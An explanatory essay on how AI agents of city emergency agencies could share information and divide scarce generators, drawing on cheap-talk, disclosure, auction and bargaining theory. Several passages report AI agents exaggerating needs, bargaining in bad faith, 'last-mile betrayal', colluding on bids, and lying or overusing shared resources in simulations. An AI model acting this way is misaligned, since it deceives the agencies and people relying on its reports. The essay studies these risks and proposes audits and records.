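The Texas gas companies that read "critical" narrowly had no way to notice that the grid depended on a broader reading. Reid and colleagues call this kind of miscommunication between organizations a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation. A fire crew misreading the utility's "off" would be another example.

Even a date can mean different hours to different organizations. Gas producers record output by the "gas day", which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., while grid operators use the calendar day. ERCOT ordered its first cut at 1:20 a.m. on February 15, when it was still February 14 in the gas producers' records. The producers' data weren't detailed enough for FERC and NERC to separate the two days, even with months to investigate. An agent that matched the records by date during the storm would have compared more than seven hours of power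 cuts with the wrong day's gas output.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations share definitions and message formats and test their agents together. The organizations' agreement should also specify which reading is authoritative in a dispute, because otherwise each organization can insist that its own agent was right.

Replacing labels with measurements also helps. A generator request could give the number of people who depend on a site, the time its batteries will run out, and what will fail then, instead of calling the site "critical". To find the remaining differences, agencies could give all their agents the same 50 invented situations and compare how they fill in the form. If the police agent marks a street "passable" and the transit agent marks it "blocked", both may be right, because a police car can get through gaps that a bus can't. The form then needs a separate entry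 for each type of vehicle.

### How much an unverifiable claim can convey

Clear definitions and a good meeting format don't help much if an agency gains by misreporting. Its agent may misreport without being told to, since an agent instructed only to get a generator may find that exaggerating works. Reid and colleagues note that AI agents have already bargained in bad faith in simulations of trading and investment.

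Economists use the term *cheap talk* for claims that can be made without penalty and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

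For example, suppose the fire service needs a generator for between 0 and 12 hours, with every length equally likely. The pool wants to lend it for exactly as long as necessary, but the fire service would like one extra hour for safety. If the pool believed exact figures, the fire agent would add an hour to each request. The pool would learn to subtract an hour, the agent would then add two, and soon the pool could not infer the real need from the requests.

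Two vague messages can still work, "short" for needs under 4 hours and "long" for the rest. The pool then lends the generator for 2 hours or 8, the middle of each range. If the fire service needs 3 hours, it wants 4, which includes a one-hour safety margin. That is closer to 2 than to 8, so it truthfully reports "short". If it needs 5 hours, it wants 6, which is closer to 8, so it reports "long". With a safety margin of only half an hour, three ranges would work (under 2 hours, 2 to 6, and over 6). With a margin of 3 hours or more, the pool would learn nothing from any set of messages. Agencies that can't check each other's requests should therefore probably ask for two or three broad categories and not trust figures that look precise.

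Choosing who gets a generator is harder, because each agency wants it whether its need is great or small. Suppose a single generator is worth either 9 or 3 to the fire service, with equal probability, and only the fire service knows which. Everyone knows it is worth 5 to transit.

| Value to the fire service | Result with honest reports | Result if fire always reports "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Fire gets it, worth 9 | Fire gets it, worth 9 |
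| 3 | Transit gets it, worth 5 | Fire gets it, worth 3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

If the fire service always reports "high", its report is useless to the pool. The pool should still give it the generator, which is worth 6 on average to the fire service and only 5 to transit. But the city loses 1 on average compared with honest reporting. Each false claim gains the fire service 3 and deprives transit of 5.

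### Making exaggeration costly

Audits can remove the fire service's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the pool checks a quarter of all "high" claims afterwards and penalizes any it finds to be false. A false claim still gains 3, but it now carries a one-in-four chance of the penalty. Honesty is the better choice if a quarter of the penalty is more than 3, so the penalty must exceed 12. The pool's rule is then *incentive compatible*, meaning that no party gains by misreporting. Payments can also make honest reporting the better choice.

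In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If auditors recognize only half of the false claims they examine, that chance falls to one in eight and the penalty must exceed 24. If auditors recognize every false claim they examine, arrive before the generator, and can refuse to deliver it, a false claim succeeds three times in four, so its expected gain falls to 2.25 and a penalty above 9 is enough.

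It is less clear what a penalty of 12 would be in practice. A fine between two public agencies mostly moves taxpayers' money around. If the fire service loses its priority for the next few generators, the penalty falls on the people it protects. It seems safer to sanction the organization after the emergency, such as with a public finding or closer supervision of its agent, though it is hard to know whether this deters as much.

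Auditors also have to tell a lie from an honest mistake. A truthful request for a generator to run a pumping station can look exaggerated the next day if the wind drops and the fire dies down. Auditors should therefore judge the request against the information the agent had at the time, which requires a log the agent can't edit.

The inspections that followed the Texas law show the limits of checking claims. E&E News' *Documents show major gaps in Texas gas inspections* reviewed records of more than 3,600. Inspectors asked operators whether they had applied for critical status and prepared for winter, but someone still has to check the answers. Inspectors also looked at company records and visited most sites, but they skipped more than 30 of the 401 pipeline and storage facilities on the list because of "time constraints". Skipping some sites at random does little harm, but owners of remote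 sites may make false claims if they know that nobody will come.

Facilities also have a reason to exaggerate how critical they are, since utilities protect sites on the critical list from power cuts. Each protected site leaves fewer customers to share the cuts, and Texas utilities were already struggling to rotate outages during the storm. The 2021 law therefore allows critical status only for facilities that are prepared to operate in a weather emergency. Preparation costs money, so the rule should discourage empty claims better than a form would.

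Reputation gives weaker protection. Other agencies could record how often each agent's claims prove true, but Reid and colleagues warn of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then exploits it when the stakes are highest. A disaster is such a moment, so an agent's good record on ordinary days may be a poor predictor of its honesty then.

### When checkable evidence draws out the truth

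*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from situations in which people can withhold information but not lie about it. The police agent would be in the second situation if its only options were to send a signed reading from the radio site's batteries or to send nothing.

Suppose the urgency of the police request is 9, 7, 5 or 3, each equally likely. If the police never sent a reading, the pool would assume the average, 6. The police therefore do better by sending the reading when the urgency is 9 or 7. The pool can then infer that silence means 5 or 3, so it treats silence as 4. Now the police also gain by proving a 5, so they withhold only a 3. Economists call this *unraveling*, and it happens because the police can prove their urgency. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the result to work by Paul Milgrom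 and Sanford Grossman in 1981.

Unraveling can stop early if silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose the blackout has a 50 percent chance of having broken the link to the battery sensor, and the pool can't tell whether it has. The pool should then treat silence as about 5.3, so the police do better by hiding a 5 as well as a 3. Since broken links are common in a crisis, unraveling may be least reliable when a city needs it most. If the sensor reports directly to the pool over a link the pool can test, the police can't pass off a hidden reading as a broken link.

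Disclosure can also harm the agency that discloses. Revealing a radio site may expose it to attack, and the pool doesn't know how much the police fear that, so their silence could mean either that they need little or that they strongly fear an attack. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models senders for whom the harm from disclosing varies unpredictably, and shows that some can stay silent in equilibrium. Whenever such an equilibrium exists, full unraveling fails a standard test of whether an equilibrium is plausible.

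Sometimes the receiver would use complete information against the sender. For example, a utility that proves it has three spare repair crews may lose all three. In such cases, according to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), many outcomes are possible, and some leave the sender worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

In earlier models of disclosure, the receiver knows the sender's motives and the sender ends up revealing everything. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) instead models a seller whose profit is secret and who shows only sufficiently favorable evidence. This is a reason for agencies to publish their agents' objectives. If the other agencies know what the police agent is trying to achieve, they can judge more accurately what its silence means.

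Fear of blame makes it hardest to be the first to admit an error. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) models people who are at risk if they speak out when few others do, but safer when many do. Either widespread silence or widespread openness can last, depending on what people expect of each other. After a fire, each agency might admit its agent's errors only if the others did the same. A neutral body could collect the admissions and release them together once every agency has submitted one.

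### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton study a case where proving a claim also exposes a weakness. Two countries are close to war over territory, and only the second knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could confirm its strength, but they would also learn the location of a weak point that the first country could attack. The second country may therefore refuse the inspection, and if the first country thinks the army is probably weak, they fight a war both had reason to avoid. The police face a milder version of this problem, because the record that proves their batteries are failing also shows where the site is and how to get in.

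DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each party attach conditions to both its actions and its disclosures. For the radio site, it would work roughly like this:

1. The police and the pool choose a target outcome. For example, the police get a generator if the batteries will last less than an hour, and the pool uses the site record only to decide that.
2. Each agent submits a rule that fixes what it will do and what it will reveal, depending on the other agents' rules.
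3. If the rules match the target, the police agent sends the record and the pool acts on it.
4. If an agent's rule doesn't match, the others tell it nothing and carry out a punishment they have chosen in advance.

A proof shows that conditional disclosure can sustain any feasible outcome in which each party expects to do at least as well as it would under the others' punishment. That includes every efficient outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Unconditional disclosure can't always achieve this.

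They also show how computer programs could carry out the scheme by simulating each other. Two programs that always simulate each other first would run forever, so each one occasionally discloses and cooperates without running the simulation. A cheater can exploit this, but if a program does it 1 percent of the time, the cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

The assumptions are demanding. Disclosures must be true, and each party must be able to read the other's rule and confirm that it governs the other's behavior. Sharing the code could also reveal the secret the code is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They acknowledge that current institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency, and that agents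 from different developers may not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

The punishment is an even bigger problem in an emergency, because the pool can't credibly threaten to take away police officers' radios for a record their agent withheld. Agencies can get part of the benefit from ordinary law. Order 787, for example, allows disclosure on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass the information on. But a regulator can enforce that condition only after someone has broken it, so the most sensitive details still need stronger protection.

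### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared message format with defined terms | Agents leave out facts or use words differently. | An agency enters a false figure. |
| Certified claim | An agency will prove its need but not reveal the details. | The sensor is wrong, or nobody can measure the need. |
| Audit with a penalty | A false claim leaves evidence behind. | The evidence is gone, or the penalty doesn't matter to the agency. |
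| Data tagged with its source | Several agents repeat the same report. | The original report is false. |

A shared format should come first because it takes little effort and the other remedies depend on it. Its required fields also make agents state facts they might otherwise never mention, much like the automatic disclosure that worked well in HiddenBench.

Certified claims work well for the facts that agencies most want to protect. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has sufficient funds without showing its account balance, often using cryptography. The police could send a certificate that a site's batteries will last less than two hours without revealing the site's location. Cryptography can verify who issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it, but not that the battery meter works. Someone all the agencies trust, such as a technician from the regional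 pool, would have to inspect the meter before the crisis.

Audits are best for judgments that meters can't measure, such as how likely a fire is to spread. An audit can correct the allocation it examines only if the auditor can reach the site before the generator does.

Tagging, which Reid and colleagues describe as a way to trace malicious instructions, also prevents double counting. Suppose one caller tells 911 that a pole has fallen across the detour, and the fire, police and transit agents all pass the report on. Without tags, the utility's agent sees three confirmations. If each copy carries the number of the original call, the agent can recognize the copies as one unconfirmed report. If the caller was wrong, every agency can also find the plans that relied on the call. A tag can endanger a confidential source, so the police may need to use a random number that only they can connect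 to a name.

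## Dividing scarce resources among agencies

The regional pool has only two generators to lend, so it cannot supply all four agencies even if they report their needs honestly. Dividing them requires what economists call a *mechanism*, a rule that turns the parties' reports into an allocation and sometimes into payments. The main choices, from simplest to most demanding, are a fixed order of priority, a ranking by a joint body, an auction and a budget of tokens.

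The invented figures below show how much good each generator would do, on a single scale that every agency accepts for now. Each agency knows only its own row.

| Agency | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Fire service | 9 | 4 |
| Transit operator | 7 | 5 |
| Police force | 6 | 1 |
| Electricity utility | 3 | 2 |

The city does best if the fire service and transit get one generator each, for a total of 16.

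### A fixed order of priority

The agencies could agree in advance that the fire service chooses first, then the police, then transit, then the utility. Software can apply this order in well under a second, and the only input it needs is which agency is asking. But the order doesn't account for how much each agency needs. If the fire service may take everything it can use, it takes both generators and the total is 13. With a limit of one each, the second generator goes to the police and the total is 15, which is 1 below the best possible total. That loss is small enough that a fixed order suits the road corridor, where a decision has to come within seconds and there is no time for a better method.

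Most real priority rules rank purposes. Agencies can game such rules, unlike a list that ranks the agencies by name. The US wildfire rules, the National Interagency Fire Center's *National Interagency Standards for Resource Mobilization*, make protecting human life the single overriding priority, so an agency can move up the list by describing its request as lifesaving.

The same standards contain a rule that is harder to exploit. The first response to a new fire takes priority over fires that crews are already fighting, even though those are usually bigger, because a crew achieves more while a fire is small. The first response controls 97 to 99 percent of US wildfires, according to Nguyen, Belval and colleagues in *A historical analysis of factors driving the daily prioritization of wildland fires* (2026).

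Under the standards, each area also sets a *drawdown level*, the number of crews and engines it must keep at home for new fires, and other areas can't claim those. National officials can also put crews who are working on one fire on a "ready reserve", which means the crews must be able to leave for another fire in less than two hours. The substation city could use both ideas. An agency could set its drawdown level too high to avoid lending, so the agencies should approve each other's levels.

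### A ranking by a joint body

California's multi-agency coordination groups, the joint bodies that rank incidents, score each fire daily on 12 criteria worth up to 5 points each. For example, a potential evacuation earns 1 or 2 points, a precautionary one 3 or 4, and one in progress 5. The information comes from a status report that the fire's own managers file, usually once a day.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that searches these reports for keywords and awards the points automatically. Its rankings agreed well with the official ones for 4,671 daily fire records from 2016 to 2020. Officials therefore seem to follow their own scheme closely, although they are free to depart from it. The rankings depended most on threats and damage to buildings, the size of the fire and evacuations.

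Software could redo such a ranking every few minutes. But if a keyword search can reproduce the official ranking, an agent that writes the reports can learn which words raise the score. It could also learn to recommend evacuations early, because an evacuation in progress also raises it. An automated ranking should therefore rely on audited measurements.

Severity points also don't measure how much one more crew would help. In the generator example, a group that ranks the fire service first and fills its whole request gets a total benefit of 13 for the city. If the group instead ranks each generator separately by the benefit it would add, the generators that add 9 and 7 come first, and the total is 16. California's groups can correct for this by hand, for example by favoring a fire that is still small if extra crews could make a large difference there.

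Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026) reports that Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues are developing a more systematic method. It predicts how several fires would develop under different levels of firefighting, and uses the predictions to help decide where to send crews. This addresses the right question, but someone still has to supply honest data and decide how to weigh homes against forests.

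### A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction

An auction can give agencies a reason to report their needs honestly, without a joint body to judge every request. In the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, each winner pays for the loss its win causes the other bidders.

1. Each agency reports what a first and a second generator would be worth to it.
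2. The pool chooses the division with the highest total.
3. For each winner, the pool works out how much the other agencies would have got if that winner had stayed away. The winner pays the difference between that and what they actually get.

With honest reports, the fire service and transit win.

| Winner | What the others would get without it | What the others get with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
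| Fire service | 13 (transit 7, police 6) | 7 (transit) | 6 |
| Transit operator | 15 (fire 9, police 6) | 9 (fire) | 6 |

The fire service comes out 3 ahead and transit 1 ahead. The police and the utility get nothing and pay nothing.

Suppose the police claim that their first generator is worth 10 when it is really worth 6. If nobody pays, the police get a generator that would have gone to transit, and the true total value falls from 16 to 15. Under VCG, the police would have to pay 7, because the other agencies would have had a total of 16 without them and now have 9. That is more than the generator is worth to the police, so they do better by telling the truth.

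The fire service can't gain by overstating the value of its second generator either. If it claimed 8 instead of 4, it would win both generators and pay 13, exactly what they are worth to it. An honest report would leave it 3 ahead.

The reason is general. An agency's payment is

(the most the others could get without it) − (what the others get under the chosen division).

Subtract this from what the agency itself gets, and it is left with

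(the total for everyone, including itself) − (the most the others could get without it).

The agency can't influence the last term, so it can improve its own result only by helping the pool find the division with the highest true total. An honest report does that whatever the other agencies report.

A computer can solve this example almost instantly. The work grows quickly with more kinds of equipment, because an agency may value items in combination, such as a generator with a truck to move it. With ten different items, each agency would have to value 1,023 combinations.

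### Units, payments and collusion

The calculation assumes a common scale for lives, order and service. The agencies have to agree on that scale politically, and the choice can change the result. If an official reduced all of transit's figures by 15 percent, its first generator would be worth 5.95 and the police would win it instead, even though nobody had lied. An auction gives agencies a reason to be honest about their needs, but they will probably fight over the scale instead.

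The payments are also a problem. Public agencies rarely bid against each other with money during an emergency, and a city wouldn't want the agency with the largest budget to win. The pool also can't simply hand the money back. If it split the 12 it collects equally among the four agencies, each would get 3. The police could then claim that a generator is worth 6.9 to them. They would still lose, but the two winners would each pay 6.9, and the police's share of the refund would rise to 3.45. To prevent this, an agency's own report must not affect how much of the money it receives.

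VCG protects against manipulation by one agency acting alone, but a group can get around it. If the police agree not to bid, the fire service pays 5 instead of 6 and transit pays 4 instead of 6. The winners could reward the police with a favor elsewhere. This scheme changes only the payments, but collusion can also send the generators to the wrong agencies. Suppose transit has dropped out and the fire service's pumps now need both generators, which are worth 12 together and nothing separately. One generator is worth 6 to the police and 3 to the utility, so the fire service should win. If the police and the utility each falsely claim 12 for one generator, they win and pay nothing, because the other's claim alone is as high as the fire service's bid. The city then gets a value of 9 instead of 12. AI agents that talk to each other all day could find such a scheme faster than officials would,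 so the agencies need to ban side agreements about bids and keep records of the agents' messages.

Another gap is that the utility's low values count only what a generator is worth to the utility, even though getting the neighboring substation running could bring power back for everyone. VCG can take this wider benefit into account if each agency reports a value for every way of dividing the generators, including those where it gets none. This is feasible here because two identical generators can be divided among four agencies in ten ways, but reporting all the values soon becomes unmanageable with more resources.

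Needs also change while the generator is on the truck. Running the auction again every ten minutes would keep the figures current, but it would no longer guarantee honest reports, because an agency might misreport now to get a better price later. Economists have designed auctions for changing needs, but these require the organizer to have a good model of how the needs will change, which is hard to get in a disaster.

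### What two impossibility theorems rule out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that, for many decisions, no rule without payments is fair, efficient and impossible to manipulate. An agency buying coordination software may still hear a supplier claim to have found one.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one of at least three outcomes, where each outcome can win under some set of reported rankings. It assumes that the parties may rank the outcomes in any order and that the rule uses neither payments nor chance. Any such rule either makes one party a dictator, who always gets its favorite outcome, or sometimes lets a party gain by misreporting its ranking. If agencies vote on three evacuation plans, for example, an agency whose favorite has no chance can do better by voting for its second choice.

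Some methods fall outside the theorem's conditions. A majority vote between two plans is safe from this kind of manipulation. The theorem does not apply to VCG because VCG uses payments. It also does not apply to dividing equipment in a fixed order, because each agency cares only about its own share, which rules out many of the rankings the theorem allows.

Taking the middle request also removes the incentive to exaggerate when the choice is a single number and each agency wants it as close as possible to its own ideal. Suppose the fire service wants to reserve the corridor for emergency vehicles for 40 minutes, the police want 25 and transit wants 10. The average and the middle request are both 25. If the rule took the average, the fire service could raise the result to 40 by asking for 85, but that would not change the middle request. The middle request ignores how strongly each agency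 feels, so this rule is best for questions where no answer is disastrous.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a different theorem about a trade between one owner and one buyer. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in ranges that overlap, so it is not certain in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no mechanism can do all of the following: make honesty the best policy, complete every worthwhile trade, leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and run without outside money.

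For example, suppose the police have a generator that transit wants, and its value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If it is worth 7 to transit and 5 to the police, transit should get it. Under VCG, transit would pay 5 and the police would receive 7, so somebody else would have to contribute 2. Without that money, the best possible mechanism completes a trade only when the generator is worth at least 3 more to transit than to the police, so the police would keep it in this case. On average, this mechanism gives the two agencies about 84 percent of the benefit of perfect trading.

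This theorem applies when agencies want to borrow from each other, but not to the regional pool, which has no private use for its generators. A city could cover the shortfall or require agencies to lend. It could also have agencies buy equipment jointly, because economists have shown that parties with roughly equal shares in an item can often settle efficiently who should have it.

### Budgets of tokens

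Agencies can bid for shared resources with tokens instead of money. Each agency gets a budget of tokens, an artificial currency that it can spend only on those resources. An agency that exaggerates its needs now will have fewer tokens for later bids.

The best-known example is Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks. It used to rank them by need and offer each shipment to the one at the top, which went wrong if that food bank didn't want the load, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025). Altmann, an economist at Oxford, describes the old system as a queue for an essentially random truckload. Headquarters couldn't see what each food bank lacked, because local donations differed between food banks and changed over time.

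In 2005, Feeding America switched to an online auction for food with a currency called "shares", according to *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016) by Prendergast, the economist behind the design. The charity kept its formula for measuring need but used it to hand out shares instead of food (Conversable Economist, *How food banks use markets*, 2017). Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday, and the highest bid wins the load. The system was still running in late 2025, and the charity returned the spent shares to the food banks every day (Marketplace, *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food*, 2025).

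One member of the redesign group, who ran a food bank in Michigan, objected at the start that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets. Using shares addresses part of that objection, because a food bank with rich donors can't buy more shares.

Prendergast found that when food banks could bid for food, they chose very differently from what headquarters had been sending them, with some preferring quantity and others quality. The supply of food rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time the auction was introduced, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the auction caused the increase. Altmann used the bids to estimate what each food bank needed and concluded that the auction did as much good as a 17.1 percent increase in food. That figure depends on his model, but it isolates the benefit of letting food banks choose.

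Engineers have proposed a related scheme called "karma" for repeated conflicts, such as vehicles meeting at a junction. In one version, the higher bidder goes first and gives the points it bid to the other. Suppose the fire and transit agents each have 10 points and bid 6 and 2 for the corridor. The fire engines go first, and transit then has 16 points for the next conflict against the fire service's 4. Agents can settle a conflict this way in a fraction of a second, and those that give way eventually get their turn. Researchers have studied karma mostly through theory and simulations, so there is less evidence for it than for the food banks' shares.

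Both schemes depend on the parties meeting often and having urgent needs at different times. In a blackout, every agency's need peaks at once. A fire service that has fought fires all week could reach the worst night with no tokens left, and it would be absurd to refuse it the use of a road for that reason. Agents also have a reason to use all their remaining tokens just before they expire, whether or not they need what they get. Somebody still has to decide how many tokens each agency receives, which raises the problem of the common scale again.

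In the substation city, tokens would be worth trying for things the agencies compete for every week, such as road closures and shared repair crews. An official should be able to overrule the result when life is at risk. For allocating two generators in a rare blackout, a ranking by the pool looks better, with a fixed order as the default if the pool can't be reached.

### Mutual aid between states

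American states lend each other emergency crews and equipment under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), which each state has enacted as law. The receiving state must reimburse the sender for its expenses and for any loss or damage to equipment, according to the Maine Legislature's *Reimbursement*. The fuller text in PocketLaw's *Reimbursement* also allows the sender to bear some or all of the cost, and allows states to agree on a different split.

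According to EMAC's guidance for auditors, members agree before a disaster on which costs qualify and what records they need. They use a shared system to collect offers and a standard agreement to accept them. States can also prepare packages of people and equipment and write their requests in advance. City agencies could do the same, and their agents would then only need to fill in the time and place.

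Having the receiving state repay the sender's costs avoids haggling in the middle of a disaster. But two states that want the same rescue team would owe roughly the same amount, so the price can't be used to tell which of them needs it more, as bids in an auction could. Repayment also doesn't compensate the sender for the risk that a disaster strikes at home while its team is away. The compact therefore lets a state keep what it needs for its own reasonable protection. This probably makes states more willing to join, but it also means some worthwhile loans won't happen.

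A price also discourages excessive requests only if the borrower pays it. For fires that qualify for federal fire management grants, state, local and tribal governments pay 25 percent of the expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fire Management Assistance Grants*. If a crew costs $100,000 and would prevent $40,000 of damage, requesting it is a bad decision for the country, but the state gains because it pays only $25,000.

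### Whether fire commanders order too much

Researchers have studied this incentive most closely in the US Forest Service. Donovan and Brown (2005) analyzed its fire managers, who pay most firefighting costs from national accounts. Managers who use fewer crews can't spend the savings on anything else, so an extra crew is effectively free to them. They also face blame, and sometimes lawsuits, if a fire destroys homes. Thompson, Calkin and colleagues (2013), in *A Risk-Based Approach to Wildland Fire Budgetary Planning*, reviewed this research and compared the national fund to a common pasture.

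The pattern of orders fits this account. *Characterising resource use and potential inefficiencies during large-fire suppression* (Katuwal, Dunn and Calkin, 2017) estimated how much fireline, the cleared strip that stops a fire, the assigned crews could have built. They could typically have built more than the fire's final perimeter, often at least ten times as much. On average, 21 percent of a fire's total crew capacity remained at the fire after it had stopped growing. Managers reported that the fires were, on average, only 70 percent contained at that point.

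Some of this surplus may have been sensible, because crews also protect houses, fires cross finished containment lines, and nobody knows at the time that a fire has stopped for good. Katuwal and colleagues point to managers' perception of risk, and a cautious manager might over-order even if the money came from the local budget.

*The influence of incident management teams on the deployment of wildfire suppression* (Hand, Katuwal and colleagues, 2017) compared 89 teams that managed the most complex fires between 2007 and 2011. It found that the choice of team explained about 14 percent of the variation in resource use, after controlling for the fire and the landscape, and that 17 teams used significantly more than the median team. The same fire could therefore get a noticeably larger response under a different team, though most of the variation had other causes.

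Local stakes and budgets matter too. Bayham and Yoder (2020), in *Resource Allocation under Fire*, found across more than 500 wildfires that fires threatening homes get more crews and engines, and fires that start near expensive homes get more aircraft. Rossi, Kuusela and Dunn (2022), in *A microeconometric analysis of wildfire suppression decisions in the western United States*, report that new federal guidance may have made managers more willing to do something other than put out a fire completely, but that larger firefighting budgets around the same time canceled out the effect. Similarly, changing an agent's instructions may not change its behavior if its incentives stay the same.

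Records of unfilled orders don't show how much commanders exaggerate their needs. *Fire Suppression Resource Scarcity* (2020) examines orders from 2014 to 2018. On July 18, 2018, dispatchers could not fill 53 requests for large air tankers, all from just nine fires, which suggests over-ordering. But some managers ask for less than they need because they expect a refusal, others keep asking for substitutes, and the order system doesn't distinguish between these practices. It can also fail to record actual use. One air tanker had no recorded assignment for a week in July 2017, although it flew more than 22 hours that week and dropped retardant on several fires.

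These studies make it likely that commanders order more than they would if they paid, but none of them separates the effect of shared costs from the effects of caution and political pressure. There is also a real shortage of resources. According to The Colorado Sun's *Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026), the country went to its highest level of wildfire preparedness on July 18, 2026, and requests for help were still going unanswered in late August. The federal agencies had also decided to try to put out every new fire completely, which increases demand for the same crews.

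Donovan and Brown proposed giving each manager a firefighting budget and letting managers carry surpluses and deficits into later years. Thompson and colleagues worried that this would reward managers for spending less on fighting fires but not for preventing them. They suggested using simulated fires to estimate each forest's expected yearly cost, then comparing actual spending with that estimate. A forest whose managers cleared dangerous undergrowth would have a lower expected cost, as a safe driver gets cheaper insurance. A city could set its agents' token budgets in a similar way, so that an agency facing more danger would start with more tokens.

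### Language-model agents and a shared stock

AI agents can also overuse a common resource even when no rule encourages it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. In the lake version, each month five agents privately decide how much fish to catch, and then they talk. If the lake holds 100 tons and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they take much more, the stock shrinks and eventually collapses.

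Most of the groups failed to preserve the resource. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result doesn't show what current agents would do. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one attempted remedy. Before each catch, the agents read a sentence saying that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the stock will shrink next month. This addresses the possibility that agents overfish because they don't work out the long-term consequences.

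In later experiments reported in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that knew the current state of the shared environment depleted it more slowly and lied less. A city could use the common operating picture to show every agent how much fuel or battery charge remains.

It also helps to detect damage to a shared resource before it collapses. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies a shared energy store and measures how far, and for how long, its charge stays below the level at which it refills fastest. It also tracks the backup energy used and the battery capacity lost afterwards. In an emergency, these measures are more useful than checking only whether the store survives, because a shared battery that lasts one night may still be unable to supply the next.

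Most of these experiments use conditions very different from those in a city's agencies. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, every team consists of copies of one model. Agencies would probably buy their agents from different suppliers, and those agents would have different mandates.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes the experiment closest to a real shortage. Five agents share a fishery and can write rules for it as short computer programs, then vote on them. The rules can fine an agent, move resources between agents or remove one from the group. In the harshest setting, the catch can't support all five. The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted those rules down. The researchers could also steer how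 willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or others.

Voting down a rule that removes a member may be right, and a city would not want its agents to settle such questions among themselves. But the same deadlock could stop agents from agreeing that one agency must go without a generator. The principals should therefore agree on a rule for shortages themselves, before any of them knows which agency will lose out.

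## Bargaining over what no rule settles

Some disputes will fall outside the rules, however many the agencies write in advance. When to cut the feeder past the burning substation is likely to be one of them, because the right moment depends on facts that nobody had when the agencies wrote the rules. The fire and transit agents then have to bargain, which means looking for a deal that both prefer to no deal.

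Economists define a reasonable deal in several ways. AI agents often agree to terms that fit none of these definitions, and an agency may later gain by breaking any deal they reach.

### Splitting an hour on the feeder

Suppose several trains are stuck in the tunnel, so the agencies are arguing about the next hour and not just the next four minutes. If the utility cuts the line after *t* minutes, the result is worth 60 − *t* to the fire service and *t* to transit. If the two agencies don't agree, fire crews have to work from the far side of the building, which is worth 20 to the fire service, and transit staff have to walk the passengers out along the track, which is worth 10 to transit. These two values are called the *disagreement point*.

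Both sides prefer any cut between 10 and 40 minutes to no deal. To choose among these times, the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 maximizing the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is

(60 − t − 20) × (t − 10) = (40 − t) × (t − 10).

A cut at 20 or 30 minutes gives 200, and a cut at 25 minutes gives 225, the highest possible. The fire service then gets 35 and transit gets 25, each 15 more than it would have had without a deal.

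Nash proved that only this rule has all of the following properties:

- Neither side could do better without the other doing worse.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the units in which one side scores its outcomes doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the deal.

A city can use Nash's solution without putting its agencies' scores on a common scale, which an auction requires. If transit multiplied all its scores by 1,000, every product would grow by the same factor, and 25 minutes would still be best. But each agency has to score its own outcomes consistently, and its scores have to reflect how much risk it would accept for a better result.

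The disagreement point matters a great deal. If transit has put staff and lights at every emergency exit, walking passengers out may be worth 20 to it instead of 10. The product becomes (40 − t) × (t − 20), and the best cut moves to 30 minutes. Transit gains five minutes although the fire and the trains are exactly as they were. On this line, the general formula is

t = 30 + (transit's fallback − fire's fallback) / 2.

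Transit can therefore gain as much by making the fire service's fallback 10 points worse as by making its own 10 points better. Preparing the exits is a good way to strengthen its position and parking a maintenance train where the fire crews would otherwise have set up is a terrible one, but the formula rewards both equally. An agent could also claim that its fallback is better than it is, though other agents have little reason to believe the claim unless somebody can check it.

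The default action in the agencies' protocol also sets the disagreement point. If the line stays live until the agents agree, transit's fallback is much better than 10 and the fire service's is much worse than 20. The officials who choose that default are deciding much of every later bargain about the line, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

### The cost of delay

The two agencies' fallbacks add up to 30 and any deal is worth 60 in total, leaving a surplus of 30 to share. Suppose the surplus shrinks by 3 for every minute they argue. After four minutes, 18 is left, and an equal split gives each agency 9 instead of 15. After ten minutes, the surplus is gone, and a deal is worth no more than their combined fallbacks.

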